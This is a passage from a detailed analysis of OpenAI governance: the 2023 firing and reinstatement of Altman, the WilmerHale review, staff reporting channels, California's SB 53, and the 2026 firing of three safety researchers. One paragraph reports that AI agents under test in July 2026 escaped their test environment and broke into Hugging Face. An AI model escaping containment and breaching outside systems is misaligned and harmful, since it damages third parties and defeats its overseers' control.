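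| Contact | When | Who heard it? | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about Altman from Dario Amodei and colleagues | 2020 | The board | Amodei is named. Hao's account rests on interviews |
| Question about the release in India | Probably winter 2022 | McCauley | Anonymous employee, named director, partly confirmed under oath |
| Leike's email about product and revenue | After GPT-4's release in March 2023 | Directors | Named and documented |
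| Leike's complaint about computing power | Between July 2023 and May 2024 | Murati, and apparently no director | Named |
| Aschenbrenner's security memo | Probably the second half of 2023 | A couple of directors | Named, mainly his own account |
| Complaints reported by The Washington Post | Before the firing | The board | Anonymous |

These contacts took place over more than three years and concerned different problems, some of which had nothing to do with Altman's honesty. They support the view that directors were missing important information, but they fall far short of a general revolt against him.

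### The letter of 20 November

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter calling for Altman's return. (Field gives a higher count, over 750.) The signers threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The letter lists its signers by name and is the nearest thing to a poll of the whole staff.

Altman's supporters can fairly say that the people who worked for him wanted him back. Good AI researchers could easily have found other jobs, so few of them depended on his favour. If most of the staff had disliked him, the firing would have been their chance to be rid of him. The staff letter also makes it doubtful that many people outside Altman's immediate circle saw the "toxic" culture that McCauley described.

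But the staff were choosing between Altman's return and the likely break-up of the company under directors who had just appointed their second interim chief executive in three days. Someone who distrusted Altman could still prefer to have him back. Even Sutskever and Murati signed the letter, so signing it didn't necessarily mean that someone thought Altman was honest.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had been concerned about the board change that came with Altman's return because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

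#### Money

Employees had a lot of money at stake. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that OpenAI's commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions of dollars. Most staff had received equity in new contracts after OpenAI created its for-profit arm. Many were also waiting for the share sale that an investor had put on hold. Bringing Altman back was the fastest way to revive it, regardless of what he had told the directors about GPT-4.

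Many of the signers surely believed that OpenAI had to survive to carry out its mission, and that it couldn't survive without Altman. But loyalty, belief in the mission and self-interest all gave them a reason to sign, and we can't tell from the letter which mattered most. Leaving would also have been less risky than usual, because Microsoft had offered jobs to staff who followed Altman.

#### Pressure to sign

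The signers gave their names, so colleagues could work out who had not signed. Murati, whose name was listed first, had been their interim chief executive until the day before. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is secondhand, and she lost her board seat. Even if it is accurate, two founders asking for support falls short of coercion.

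Aschenbrenner, one of very few employees who didn't sign the letter, said that before OpenAI fired him, a lawyer asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been "up to during the OpenAI board events". Transformer reported that many of the others who didn't sign had also left by June 2024. They may have had their own reasons for leaving, and questions asked months later can't have influenced anyone in November. But if Aschenbrenner's account is right, employees who worried that the company would remember who hadn't signed had reason to.

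The number of people who signed reluctantly is unknown. Over 90 percent of staff signed, so many could have done so reluctantly while a majority of staff still supported Altman.

#### What the staff had not been told

The letter is hard to treat as a verdict on the firing, mainly because the signers knew so little about the reasons for it. Hao describes a meeting that OpenAI held for all staff about two hours after the announcement. Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific incident had led to the decision. Sutskever said he couldn't disclose details and suggested that people reread the announcement, which contained no examples.

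Most employees had never attended a board meeting and didn't know what Altman said there. They could judge whether he was a good boss and whether OpenAI needed him, but not whether he had misled the directors about the safety panel or the Startup Fund.

A few of them may have known about Murati's doubts before the letter went round. Nolan, citing an article by Hao in The Atlantic, reports that Murati told staff in 2023 that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". The remark, if she made it, is hard to reconcile with her testimony that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive.

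The directors were responsible for the staff's ignorance, and the signers complained in the letter that nobody had given them written evidence. The evidence would probably have changed some of their minds, but not most. By Hao's account, even Sutskever didn't think any single item in it was decisive. He and Murati knew more of the evidence than anyone else on the staff, and within three days of the firing both wanted Altman back.

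The directors had heard mainly from people with complaints, because employees who were happy with the chief executive had no reason to approach them. They therefore could not tell how the rest of the company felt, and Sutskever's guess that staff would not feel strongly either way was badly wrong. An anonymous staff survey about the company's leadership earlier in 2023 would have given them a better idea without revealing that they were thinking of firing anyone.

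## What the WilmerHale review examined and found

Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that the directors who left the board after firing Altman had made an investigation a condition of their departure. They wanted it to examine allegations that Altman had set executives against one another and hidden his financial interests, and they wanted a new board independent enough to oversee it. Taylor and Summers, who made up the new board's Special Committee, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024.

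### Who controlled the review

According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman spent the days after his firing trying to avoid an outside investigation, and told two people he worried that the mere existence of one would make him look guilty. Altman denies this, and an innocent chief executive could have had the same worry. Altman eventually agreed to a "review" of "recent events". That was less than the directors had asked for, because several of their complaints dated from 2022 or earlier.

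People involved in the negotiations said that Taylor and Summers insisted on controlling the review. Altman, who was under investigation, also helped to pick the person who would supervise it. During the talks he texted Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo with himself as chief executive, "and then bret handles the investigation".

Taylor and Summers gave a different account in their May 2024 reply in The Economist. They wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first step was to commission an outside review. Both accounts can be true. The old directors did accept the two men, but they did so when most of the staff were threatening to leave and the board had little bargaining power left. D'Angelo stayed on the board but did not join the Special Committee, which was sensible because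 WilmerHale would be examining his own vote.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported that Taylor and Summers interviewed several firms before choosing two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. The firm had relevant experience, having handled internal investigations of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. But the client decides which questions the lawyers examine in this kind of review, and the client here was a two-person committee made up of Taylor and Summers.

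### What WilmerHale looked at

OpenAI published a summary of the review in a little over 400 words. According to the summary, WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the former board's advisers and "other pertinent witnesses". Many employees cooperated. Taylor and Summers later said that Toner and McCauley had given "ample input".

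WilmerHale had far more evidence than the directors did when they voted, but the document and witness totals give little indication of what that evidence covered. A document can be a single email, and OpenAI did not list the witnesses or say how many of them worked below executive level. Outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers spoke to Diane Yoon and Brad Lightcap, whom Sutskever had never questioned, or to the employee who asked McCauley about India.

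OpenAI defined the subject of the review as the events around Altman's dismissal and the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board. WilmerHale also assessed the "management and governance issues" that people had raised with the old board, along with others it found itself. As written, this scope was broad enough to include everything in the Altman memo. The published scope did not include whether employees could reach the directors safely, so WilmerHale would have learned about reporting routes only incidentally.

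### The findings about the board's reasons

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing. In court two years later, Altman told Molo that there was clearly "a breakdown of trust between me and the board" and that there had been "a big difference of opinion", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Both sides can accept the phrase because it doesn't assign blame. Trust can break down because a chief executive lies to his directors or because the directors become unreasonably suspicious of him. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted on the day of the announcement that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust or how it led to the dismissal.

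The old directors' public statement of 17 November said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. In the finding most favourable to them, WilmerHale concluded that the statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This is strong evidence against theories that the directors used candour as a cover for some other motive. But WilmerHale was confirming only what their reasons were, and they could still have been wrong about Altman.

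The directors also said in that statement that they acted after a "deliberative review process", while WilmerHale found that they acted "without a full inquiry". These descriptions can both be accurate only if "deliberative" meant that the directors had talked at length, which is how Toner remembers the process. Most readers of the statement probably assumed that someone had investigated.

WilmerHale also found that the directors expected the firing to ease "internal management challenges" and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. The quoted phrase is the clearest sign of Sutskever's and Murati's complaints in the published findings. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that some directors had feared that the two would leave if nobody dealt with Altman's behaviour, and that other talented staff might follow. If so, the directors fired Altman partly to keep staff, but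 the firing led most employees to threaten to leave.

According to the summary, WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted out of worry about OpenAI's finances, how fast it was developing its technology, whether its products were safe and secure, or what it had told investors and commercial partners. Toner had already denied the most popular of these theories. When she left the board, she wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company (Fortune, 2023).

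OpenAI had a practical reason to publish the finding about investors, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into whether the company had misled them. The inquiry is no reason to doubt the finding, since the old directors had never accused Altman of deceiving investors. But it may help explain why OpenAI listed so many complaints the directors had not made and said so little about their actual complaint.

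### No full inquiry and no hearing

WilmerHale criticised how the directors carried out the firing. They acted on an "abridged timeframe", gave key stakeholders no notice, and did not let Altman respond to their concerns. This is the finding best supported by other sources. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed, and Altman testified that the directors would not tell him what he had done.

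Farrow and Marantz describe a tense call after the firing in which the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call say he answered, "I can't change my personality." One director took this as an admission that he would keep lying. Altman doesn't recall the exchange and says he may have meant that he tries to be "a unifying force".

The call was a poor substitute for a hearing. By then Altman was fighting for his job, and the directors were defending a decision they had already announced and asking about his character in general. An earlier meeting about the GPT-4 approvals or the Startup Fund, with the documents available, would have given him something specific to answer.

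This criticism of the board's process is only a limited defence of Altman, because a board can reach the right decision by a bad process. WilmerHale did not say that a longer inquiry would have cleared him. The published findings don't include Altman's response to the allegations, if the lawyers put them to him.

### Allowed to dismiss, but not obliged to

WilmerHale's best-known finding is that the directors "acted within [their] broad discretion" in firing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

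A board can replace a chief executive without proving misconduct, for example because it has lost confidence in him, wants a different strategy, or finds that his managers can't work with him. It is obliged to dismiss him only in extreme cases, where keeping him would mean failing in its own duties, as it would if directors learned that he was stealing from the company and planned to continue. In a wide range of less extreme cases, one sensible board would fire him and another would give him a warning.

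WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require the directors to fire him. Press coverage often overstated this finding. Gerut wrote that the firm had absolved the board while "also finding that the board should not have fired Altman", a finding that is not in OpenAI's summary. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) was more precise in its opening sentence, which said he was cleared of wrongdoing that would have mandated firing, but its headline omitted that qualification.

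Some of Altman's defenders conclude instead that WilmerHale can't have found any lies, because lying to directors would require dismissal. This doesn't follow, because directors who catch a chief executive in a lie may decide that a reprimand and closer supervision are enough. Toner already distrusted Altman when she suggested giving him specific goals and assessing him again after a year, so she evidently did not think his conduct required dismissal.

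Farrow and Marantz report that the lawyers spent much of their effort looking for clear criminality and concluded on that basis that Altman could stay. A person close to the inquiry told the reporters that it had not found Altman to be "a George Washington cherry tree of integrity", a reference to the legend of the boy who could not tell a lie. If this account is right, "did not mandate removal" means roughly that the lawyers found no crime or anything comparable, though the old directors had never alleged a crime.

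WilmerHale's findings are also separate from the new board's decision to keep Altman. According to OpenAI, Taylor and Summers considered the findings and then recommended that the full board endorse his return. The phrase "full confidence" is theirs and the board's, and OpenAI did not attribute it to the lawyers. Taylor and Summers were two of the three members of the board that received their recommendation. The third, D'Angelo, apparently agreed, since Taylor called the conclusion unanimous.

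D'Angelo's support counts somewhat in Altman's favor, because D'Angelo had voted for the firing less than four months earlier and knew the old board's evidence. But he faced a different decision in March 2024, when dismissing Altman again would very probably have set off the same revolt.

### False statements about safety reviews

McCauley testified that Altman's statements about safety reviews contributed to the firing. That seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that the decision did not come from concerns about product safety.

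Most of the conflict disappears once we separate whether a product is safe from whether a statement about it is true. Even if the two GPT-4 features that the safety panel had not approved were harmless, the directors would still have learned that they couldn't rely on Altman's word about what the panel had decided. They could dismiss him for that without believing that GPT-4 would hurt anyone.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Schizer, Musk's governance expert, made this point at the trial. He said a board can't accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that none was required, even if the model proved safe. Murati's testimony undercuts Molo's example, GPT-4 Turbo, but the principle applies at least as well to the GPT-4 approvals, where Altman was speaking to the directors themselves.

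Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman. That is broader than the finding they quoted in support, which was about product safety and security. Kachwala's Reuters report then described them as answering a claim that safety concerns had necessitated the firing. Gary Marcus wrote in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that this was attacking "a strawman", because the old board's stated concern was candour and it had never claimed an immediate safety problem.

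Marcus is right about the board's statement, though Toner and McCauley had given Taylor and Summers an opening by mentioning internal safety protocols in their own article. Readers could easily have concluded that the pair fired Altman over safety.

Safety probably had more to do with the decision to fire Altman than WilmerHale's wording implies. Farrow and Marantz cite internal messages showing that directors and executives had come to think his omissions and deceptions might affect the safety of OpenAI's products. WilmerHale's finding is convincing as a claim that no particular product alarmed the directors into acting, but it is too strong if it means that safety had nothing to do with why they cared about his honesty.

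### The report that nobody wrote

People involved in the review told Farrow and Marantz that WilmerHale had not written a report. The lawyers had given their findings orally to Summers and Taylor. For two years, most people who followed the case had assumed that a written report existed and that OpenAI was keeping it private. In March 2024, Bloomberg Law attributed the findings to "a report based on a monthslong investigation".

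OpenAI's summary is consistent with this. It says WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" and doesn't mention a written report. Taylor has confirmed the main point, telling the reporters that because of the oral briefings there was "no need for a formal written report". Summers declined to comment on the record. According to a person close to the inquiry, Taylor and Summers decided against a written report partly on the advice of their personal lawyers.

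Private companies sometimes avoid written reports to limit their liability, because someone suing them may obtain the report. OpenAI had good reason to expect lawsuits. But it was also a nonprofit with a public mission, and its firing of Sam Altman had been news around the world. Many of its executives expected detailed findings. Farrow and Marantz compare OpenAI with Uber, whose board hired an outside firm in 2017 and released a 13-page summary. Uber was an ordinary private company at the time and owed the public less of an explanation.

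The missing report also affects OpenAI's directors. Altman told the reporters he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". The reporters don't name the person or say which directors went without a briefing. Altman was describing what he believed, so he may have been mistaken rather than lying.

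A written report would have made the dispute unimportant, because any new director could have read it. Summers left the board in November 2025, for reasons unrelated to the review. His successors must rely on Taylor's memory and any notes Taylor and the lawyers kept. Some directors told Farrow and Marantz that continuing doubts about the review might create "a need for another investigation".

### What staff witnesses complained about

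Six people close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Some said the investigators did not at first contact important figures at the company, and one employee complained to Summers and Taylor. That employee said the lawyers who interviewed him cared only about "what happened during the board drama", not the history of Altman's integrity. He thought they wanted to acquit Altman.

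The complaint about scope is believable, even though one witness can't know what the lawyers asked dozens of others and six unnamed people may share a grievance about the result. It matches both the "recent events" Altman had agreed to and the review's subject as OpenAI published it. Lawyers asking why the board fired Altman in November 2023 would have had little reason to spend time on what Dario Amodei's team told directors in 2020.

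Others were uncomfortable sharing concerns about Altman because they felt the investigators had not done enough to protect their anonymity. The Washington Post had reported a similar complaint in March 2024, well before the New Yorker article. It quoted a person WilmerHale had interviewed as saying that the firm offered no way to share relevant information confidentially. The Post's source could be one of the six, so these may not be separate complaints.

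Lawyers who investigate for a company can't promise a witness complete secrecy, because what they learn belongs to the client. They normally warn witnesses that the client may disclose it. But the client here was a committee of two outside directors, and WilmerHale could have agreed with them to keep witnesses' names from management. It could also have taken anonymous written statements. If it did either, the witnesses who complained don't seem to have known about it.

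They had an obvious reason to be careful. Altman had been back in charge since late November, so every employee who spoke to WilmerHale was talking about the current chief executive, who had just defeated the board that tried to remove him. Taylor and Summers could have asked him to step aside for the three months of the review, though after the staff letter that might have been impossible in practice. (OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for staff on the same day as the findings, too late for anyone to use it in the review.)

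The lawyers and Taylor reject the criticism. Some of the lawyers involved told Farrow and Marantz that the inquiry was an "independent, careful, comprehensive review that followed the facts wherever they led", and Taylor called it "thorough and independent". Two findings support them. A firm that only wanted to please Altman would hardly have concluded that the old board described its reasons accurately and had the right to fire him. But neither the lawyers nor Taylor has publicly answered the complaint about anonymity, and without a report nobody else can check how thorough the inquiry was.

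Toner and McCauley responded to the announcement with a joint statement. They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", and they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission. They evidently disagreed with the conclusion that such conduct was compatible with keeping the job, but they didn't accuse WilmerHale of any errors or give examples of deception.

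Altman apologised the same day for how he had handled a situation in which he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, writing that he should have done so "with more grace and care". He almost certainly meant his attempt to remove Toner. He did not say whether he had misrepresented McCauley's views in the process, and OpenAI did not address this in its summary.

### What the review leaves open about staff concerns

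Shortly before OpenAI announced the findings, The New York Times reported that Murati and Sutskever had each approached members of the board in October 2023 with concerns about Altman. Murati told her team, "I never reached out to the board to give feedback about Sam." She said that individual directors had contacted her, that she had told them only what Altman already knew, and that the old board was trying to make her a scapegoat. Sutskever's lawyer denied that he had approached the board.

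Murati's version may well be accurate, since Sutskever had reportedly suggested that Toner speak to her. The denial on Sutskever's behalf is much harder to reconcile with what he and Toner later said under oath.

WilmerHale was better placed than anyone to establish how staff concerns reached the directors, because it could interview the directors, read the company's messages and ask for the memos. OpenAI's summary of the review reports only that certain issues "had been brought to the prior Board's attention", which could describe a formal complaint, a private call from a fellow director or an informal question.

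OpenAI was right not to name the employees, because doing so could have exposed people who had spoken in confidence and would have discouraged others from raising concerns. But the company could have reported how many employees had contacted directors, whether they had tried management first, and whether anyone had suffered for it, without identifying anybody. Those facts would have helped the new board design a better system and helped staff decide whether to trust it.

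The review supports the conclusions that complaints about management reached the directors and influenced their decision, and that the directors acted on them without a full inquiry. The public can't tell from it whether the complaints were true, because OpenAI published no finding on any individual allegation. It also doesn't show whether fear of retaliation kept other employees from approaching the directors, and WilmerHale may not have found out either if witnesses held back for lack of anonymity. Most of what the public knows about the screenshots, the memos and the calls to Toner came a year or more later, from Hagey's reporting and testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

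## Staff routes to OpenAI's directors since 2024

On 8 March 2024, the day it published WilmerHale's findings, OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline, which it called "an anonymous reporting resource for all OpenAI employees and contractors". The board adopted the hotline along with a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and several new board committees. Under the company's published rules, a report to the hotline reaches a director only if someone on the staff decides to pass it on.

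### Who reads the reports

OpenAI opened the hotline in April 2024 under the name Integrity Line and runs it 24 hours a day, according to the introduction to its policy on raising concerns (OpenAI, 2026). Under the policy itself, dated 12 January 2026, the company's Compliance team is in charge of the line (OpenAI, 2026). Employees, interns and contractors can report anonymously by voice or in writing. OpenAI states that it has no access to data that would identify them, and Compliance can send them questions through the line.

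When someone alleges misconduct, Compliance checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator then discusses the findings with human resources and takes them to "the appropriate manager" to decide the outcome. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. This procedure is sensible for a complaint about an engineer, but Altman's only superior is the board, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy who would take a complaint about him to the board.

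Under the current policy, misconduct complaints reach the directors only if OpenAI tells the board's Audit Committee, which it "may also notify" if the allegations are serious enough. The previous version (OpenAI, 2024) described a process for sending "certain categories of concerns directly to the Audit Committee", but didn't list the categories. The practice may not have changed, but someone reading the current policy has less reason to expect a director to see their complaint. OpenAI also dropped a sentence that forbade staff to try to identify an anonymous reporter.

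Under the policy, OpenAI counts unauthorised disclosure to outsiders as misconduct, and Compliance is one of the teams that may investigate it. An employee who has shown a document to an outside expert and now wants to report a safety problem may therefore have to report it to a team that could investigate the disclosure.

OpenAI appears to have published no figures on how many people have used its hotline, what they reported or how often a report reached a director. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a little-used hotline means that staff are content or that they don't trust it.

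### Worries about safety

Under the 2024 policy, a complaint about a product launch or the company's research priorities counted as a concern about a "business or policy" choice and went to the team responsible for it. Under that policy, Jan Leike's 2023 email to the directors about the company putting products first would have gone to the people he was criticising.

The 2026 policy deals separately with "AI safety concerns", which it defines as any good-faith concerns that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include gaps in launch processes. Compliance reviews each concern with subject experts. It can decide that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or pass it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The review is meant to check whether the right people are making the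 decision with enough information, and OpenAI stresses that it is not a formal investigation.

That test suits ordinary technical disputes, which an investigator from Compliance could hardly settle. It would even have suited the GPT-4 approvals of December 2022, when the directors were relying on wrong information about what the safety panel had approved. But Compliance would first have had to know what Altman had told the board, and then tell its superiors that the mistake came from the chief executive.

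The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, compared the two versions. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) credits OpenAI with being the first leading AI company to publish such a policy and calls the new version the most comprehensive in the industry. In a survey from November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy while xAI and Anthropic reported private ones. (Anthropic has since published one.)

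AIWI found that the revision at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations. The gaps include no appeal for someone who disagrees with the outcome, no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee, and uncertainty about how independent Compliance is from executives. AIWI assessed only the document and acknowledges that OpenAI may do more in practice, but employees deciding whether to report their chief executive have to rely mostly on what they can read.

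### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to advise the board on critical safety and security decisions. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the original members were several directors, including Altman, and five senior staff. An employee who wrote to the committee about Altman would have been writing to a group that included him, much as a letter to the board's chair in 2023 would have gone to Brockman.

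In September 2024 Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who had joined the board, became the committee's chair. Altman left the committee that month, and a spokesperson declined to comment on his departure. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 the committee had four members and could halt the release of a system it found unsafe. Kolter said then that its work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including ordinary harms to users.

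The committee is more independent of management than it was at the start, but its chair, Kolter, may have less influence over who runs the company. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, a machine-compiled reference page, lists him as a member of the nonprofit's board and a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. If that's correct, he has no vote when the company's board discusses its chief executive, although he can stop a model.

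Like the old board, the committee also depends on management for information. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. In a letter to Altman that September, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. His questions show that a senator following the matter closely couldn't tell whether management had kept anything from the committee. They aren't evidence that it had, but they were fair questions after the release in India in 2022.

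Staff can presumably write to the committee. OpenAI tells employees to raise misconduct in whatever way is most comfortable, and its policy doesn't forbid emailing Kolter. But OpenAI gives them no address for the committee and doesn't promise that a director will read what they send or keep their name from management. It explicitly promises to get consent before revealing who made a report, but only in an appendix for the European Union. Elsewhere, it promises to share names only with people who need to know them.

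### The exit agreements

Former employees can tell directors things that current staff are afraid to say. In May 2024, however, Vox reported on agreements that limited what people leaving OpenAI could say about it. Platformer reported in June that the company had said it was removing some of the more onerous language.

A group of current and former staff then published an open letter calling for protection for AI whistleblowers. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. Neither offered much to the signers who had left, since OpenAI had announced the hotline for employees and contractors, and Altman was still on the committee in June 2024.

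In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, relaying The Washington Post, reported that they alleged that the agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators, and that the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower payments. The complaint concerned regulators rather than directors, but a former employee who believed that OpenAI might enforce such terms would probably have hesitated to email a board member.

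OpenAI published its concerns policy that October. It stated that staff were free to report to federal, state and local agencies, and the 2026 version adds that they needn't tell the company first. The company still bars current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. A company with valuable models needs some such rule, but it creates difficulty when staff can't explain a safety problem properly without confidential detail.

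### California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, OpenAI has also had duties under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage risk and to report certain safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces.

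Under SB 53, a large developer must give "covered employees" a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing safety risks. Other employees are still protected if they report violations of the act. OpenAI opens its reporting line to everyone, which is more than the act requires.

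For a report to qualify, a covered employee must believe in good faith either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, that means the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

The company must send anyone who makes a qualifying report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It doesn't have to share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

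This is the nearest thing OpenAI's staff have to a guaranteed route to the directors, because Compliance can't lawfully keep a qualifying report to itself. But the statute doesn't specify whether directors must receive the full report or only a summary. It also requires reports to go to the company's officers, who work for the chief executive. The exclusion doesn't stop an officer who has read the complaint from telling the accused about it.

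In January 2026 AIWI pointed out that OpenAI's policy made no explicit commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, or a separate path for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI must provide the monthly updates and quarterly reports whether or not its policy mentions them, but an employee who had read only the policy wouldn't know that the directors were entitled to see the quarterly reports.

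SB 53 also forbids retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Judges deciding whether to grant a temporary order must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

### The 2023 complaints under today's rules

Even if Murati had reported her complaints about Altman through the Integrity Line on 1 October 2023, with the current rules in force, SB 53 would not have covered most of what she and Sutskever told the independent directors. Her job would probably have made her a covered employee under the law, and his work on superalignment would have made him one.

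| Complaint | Where OpenAI's 2026 policy would probably send it | Would it qualify under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman undermined Murati and set executives against one another | Possibly nowhere, since misconduct excludes "purely interpersonal issues" that break no law or policy | No |
| Altman brought the head of human resources to meetings until Murati agreed not to go to the board | An investigation of possible retaliation | No, because her feedback was about management |
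| Altman misreported the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Compliance, as a safety concern, which it could close once the safety panel had reviewed the model | Probably not |
| Altman wrongly told directors that the panel had approved three GPT-4 features | Compliance, then perhaps the Safety and Security Committee | Possibly, because the act bans materially misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk |
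| Microsoft released a model in India without the required review | Compliance, then perhaps the Safety and Security Committee | Possibly, if the release broke OpenAI's published safety framework |
| Altman did not disclose that he owned the Startup Fund | An investigation of a conflict of interest, then perhaps the Audit Committee | No |

The two incidents that might qualify are the ones directors learned about by other means, Toner by asking for documents and McCauley from an employee's question. Neither would qualify easily, because someone would have to connect a skipped or misreported approval to a catastrophe, and in 2022 few people thought letting customers fine-tune GPT-4 could cause one.

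Anonymity wouldn't have helped Murati much either. Only a few people knew what had happened in her meetings with Altman and human resources, so anyone reading an account of them would have guessed who wrote it. Human resources also takes part in OpenAI's investigations, so it would have helped judge a complaint about meetings its own head had attended.

Even if a report had qualified, OpenAI could lawfully have waited to share it with directors until the end of December, six weeks after they fired Altman. Brockman was both an officer and a director, so he would also have been entitled to see it unless Murati had accused him too.

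So the new rules would have helped more with the safety incidents than with the complaint that mattered most to Sutskever, that senior people couldn't trust what Altman told them. Sutskever's own route, a private call to a fellow director, isn't part of either system. A conscientious Compliance officer might still have sent the complaint to the board, but in 2023 that would have required someone who worked for Altman to give the directors a case against him.

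### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The story, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

All three did work involving outside scrutiny of OpenAI or limits on its models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni took part in the same investigation and was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning well enough to catch it misbehaving. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which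 are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

#### The researchers' account

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time" and that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, and said they had no reason to help with the article because it had damaged their own work.

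Each of them also gave an individual account. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was told orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its internal policies for the investigation while conducting it.

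Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting and later asked IT to remove it, but IT did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni's case is the most closely connected to the directors. According to the letter, he did his cross-company work "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" and believed that senior people supported it. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company. On X, he wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

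#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said on 1 October that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The morning after the letter appeared, it replied on X that it had dismissed them after "a thorough investigation", as quoted by CBS News. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI said it had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

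The company told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it didn't link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. It publicly praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas" and agreed with them that keeping models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry. It gave no details of the alleged misconduct, though ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes it as saying its work required "a high degree of trust".

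#### Weighing the two accounts

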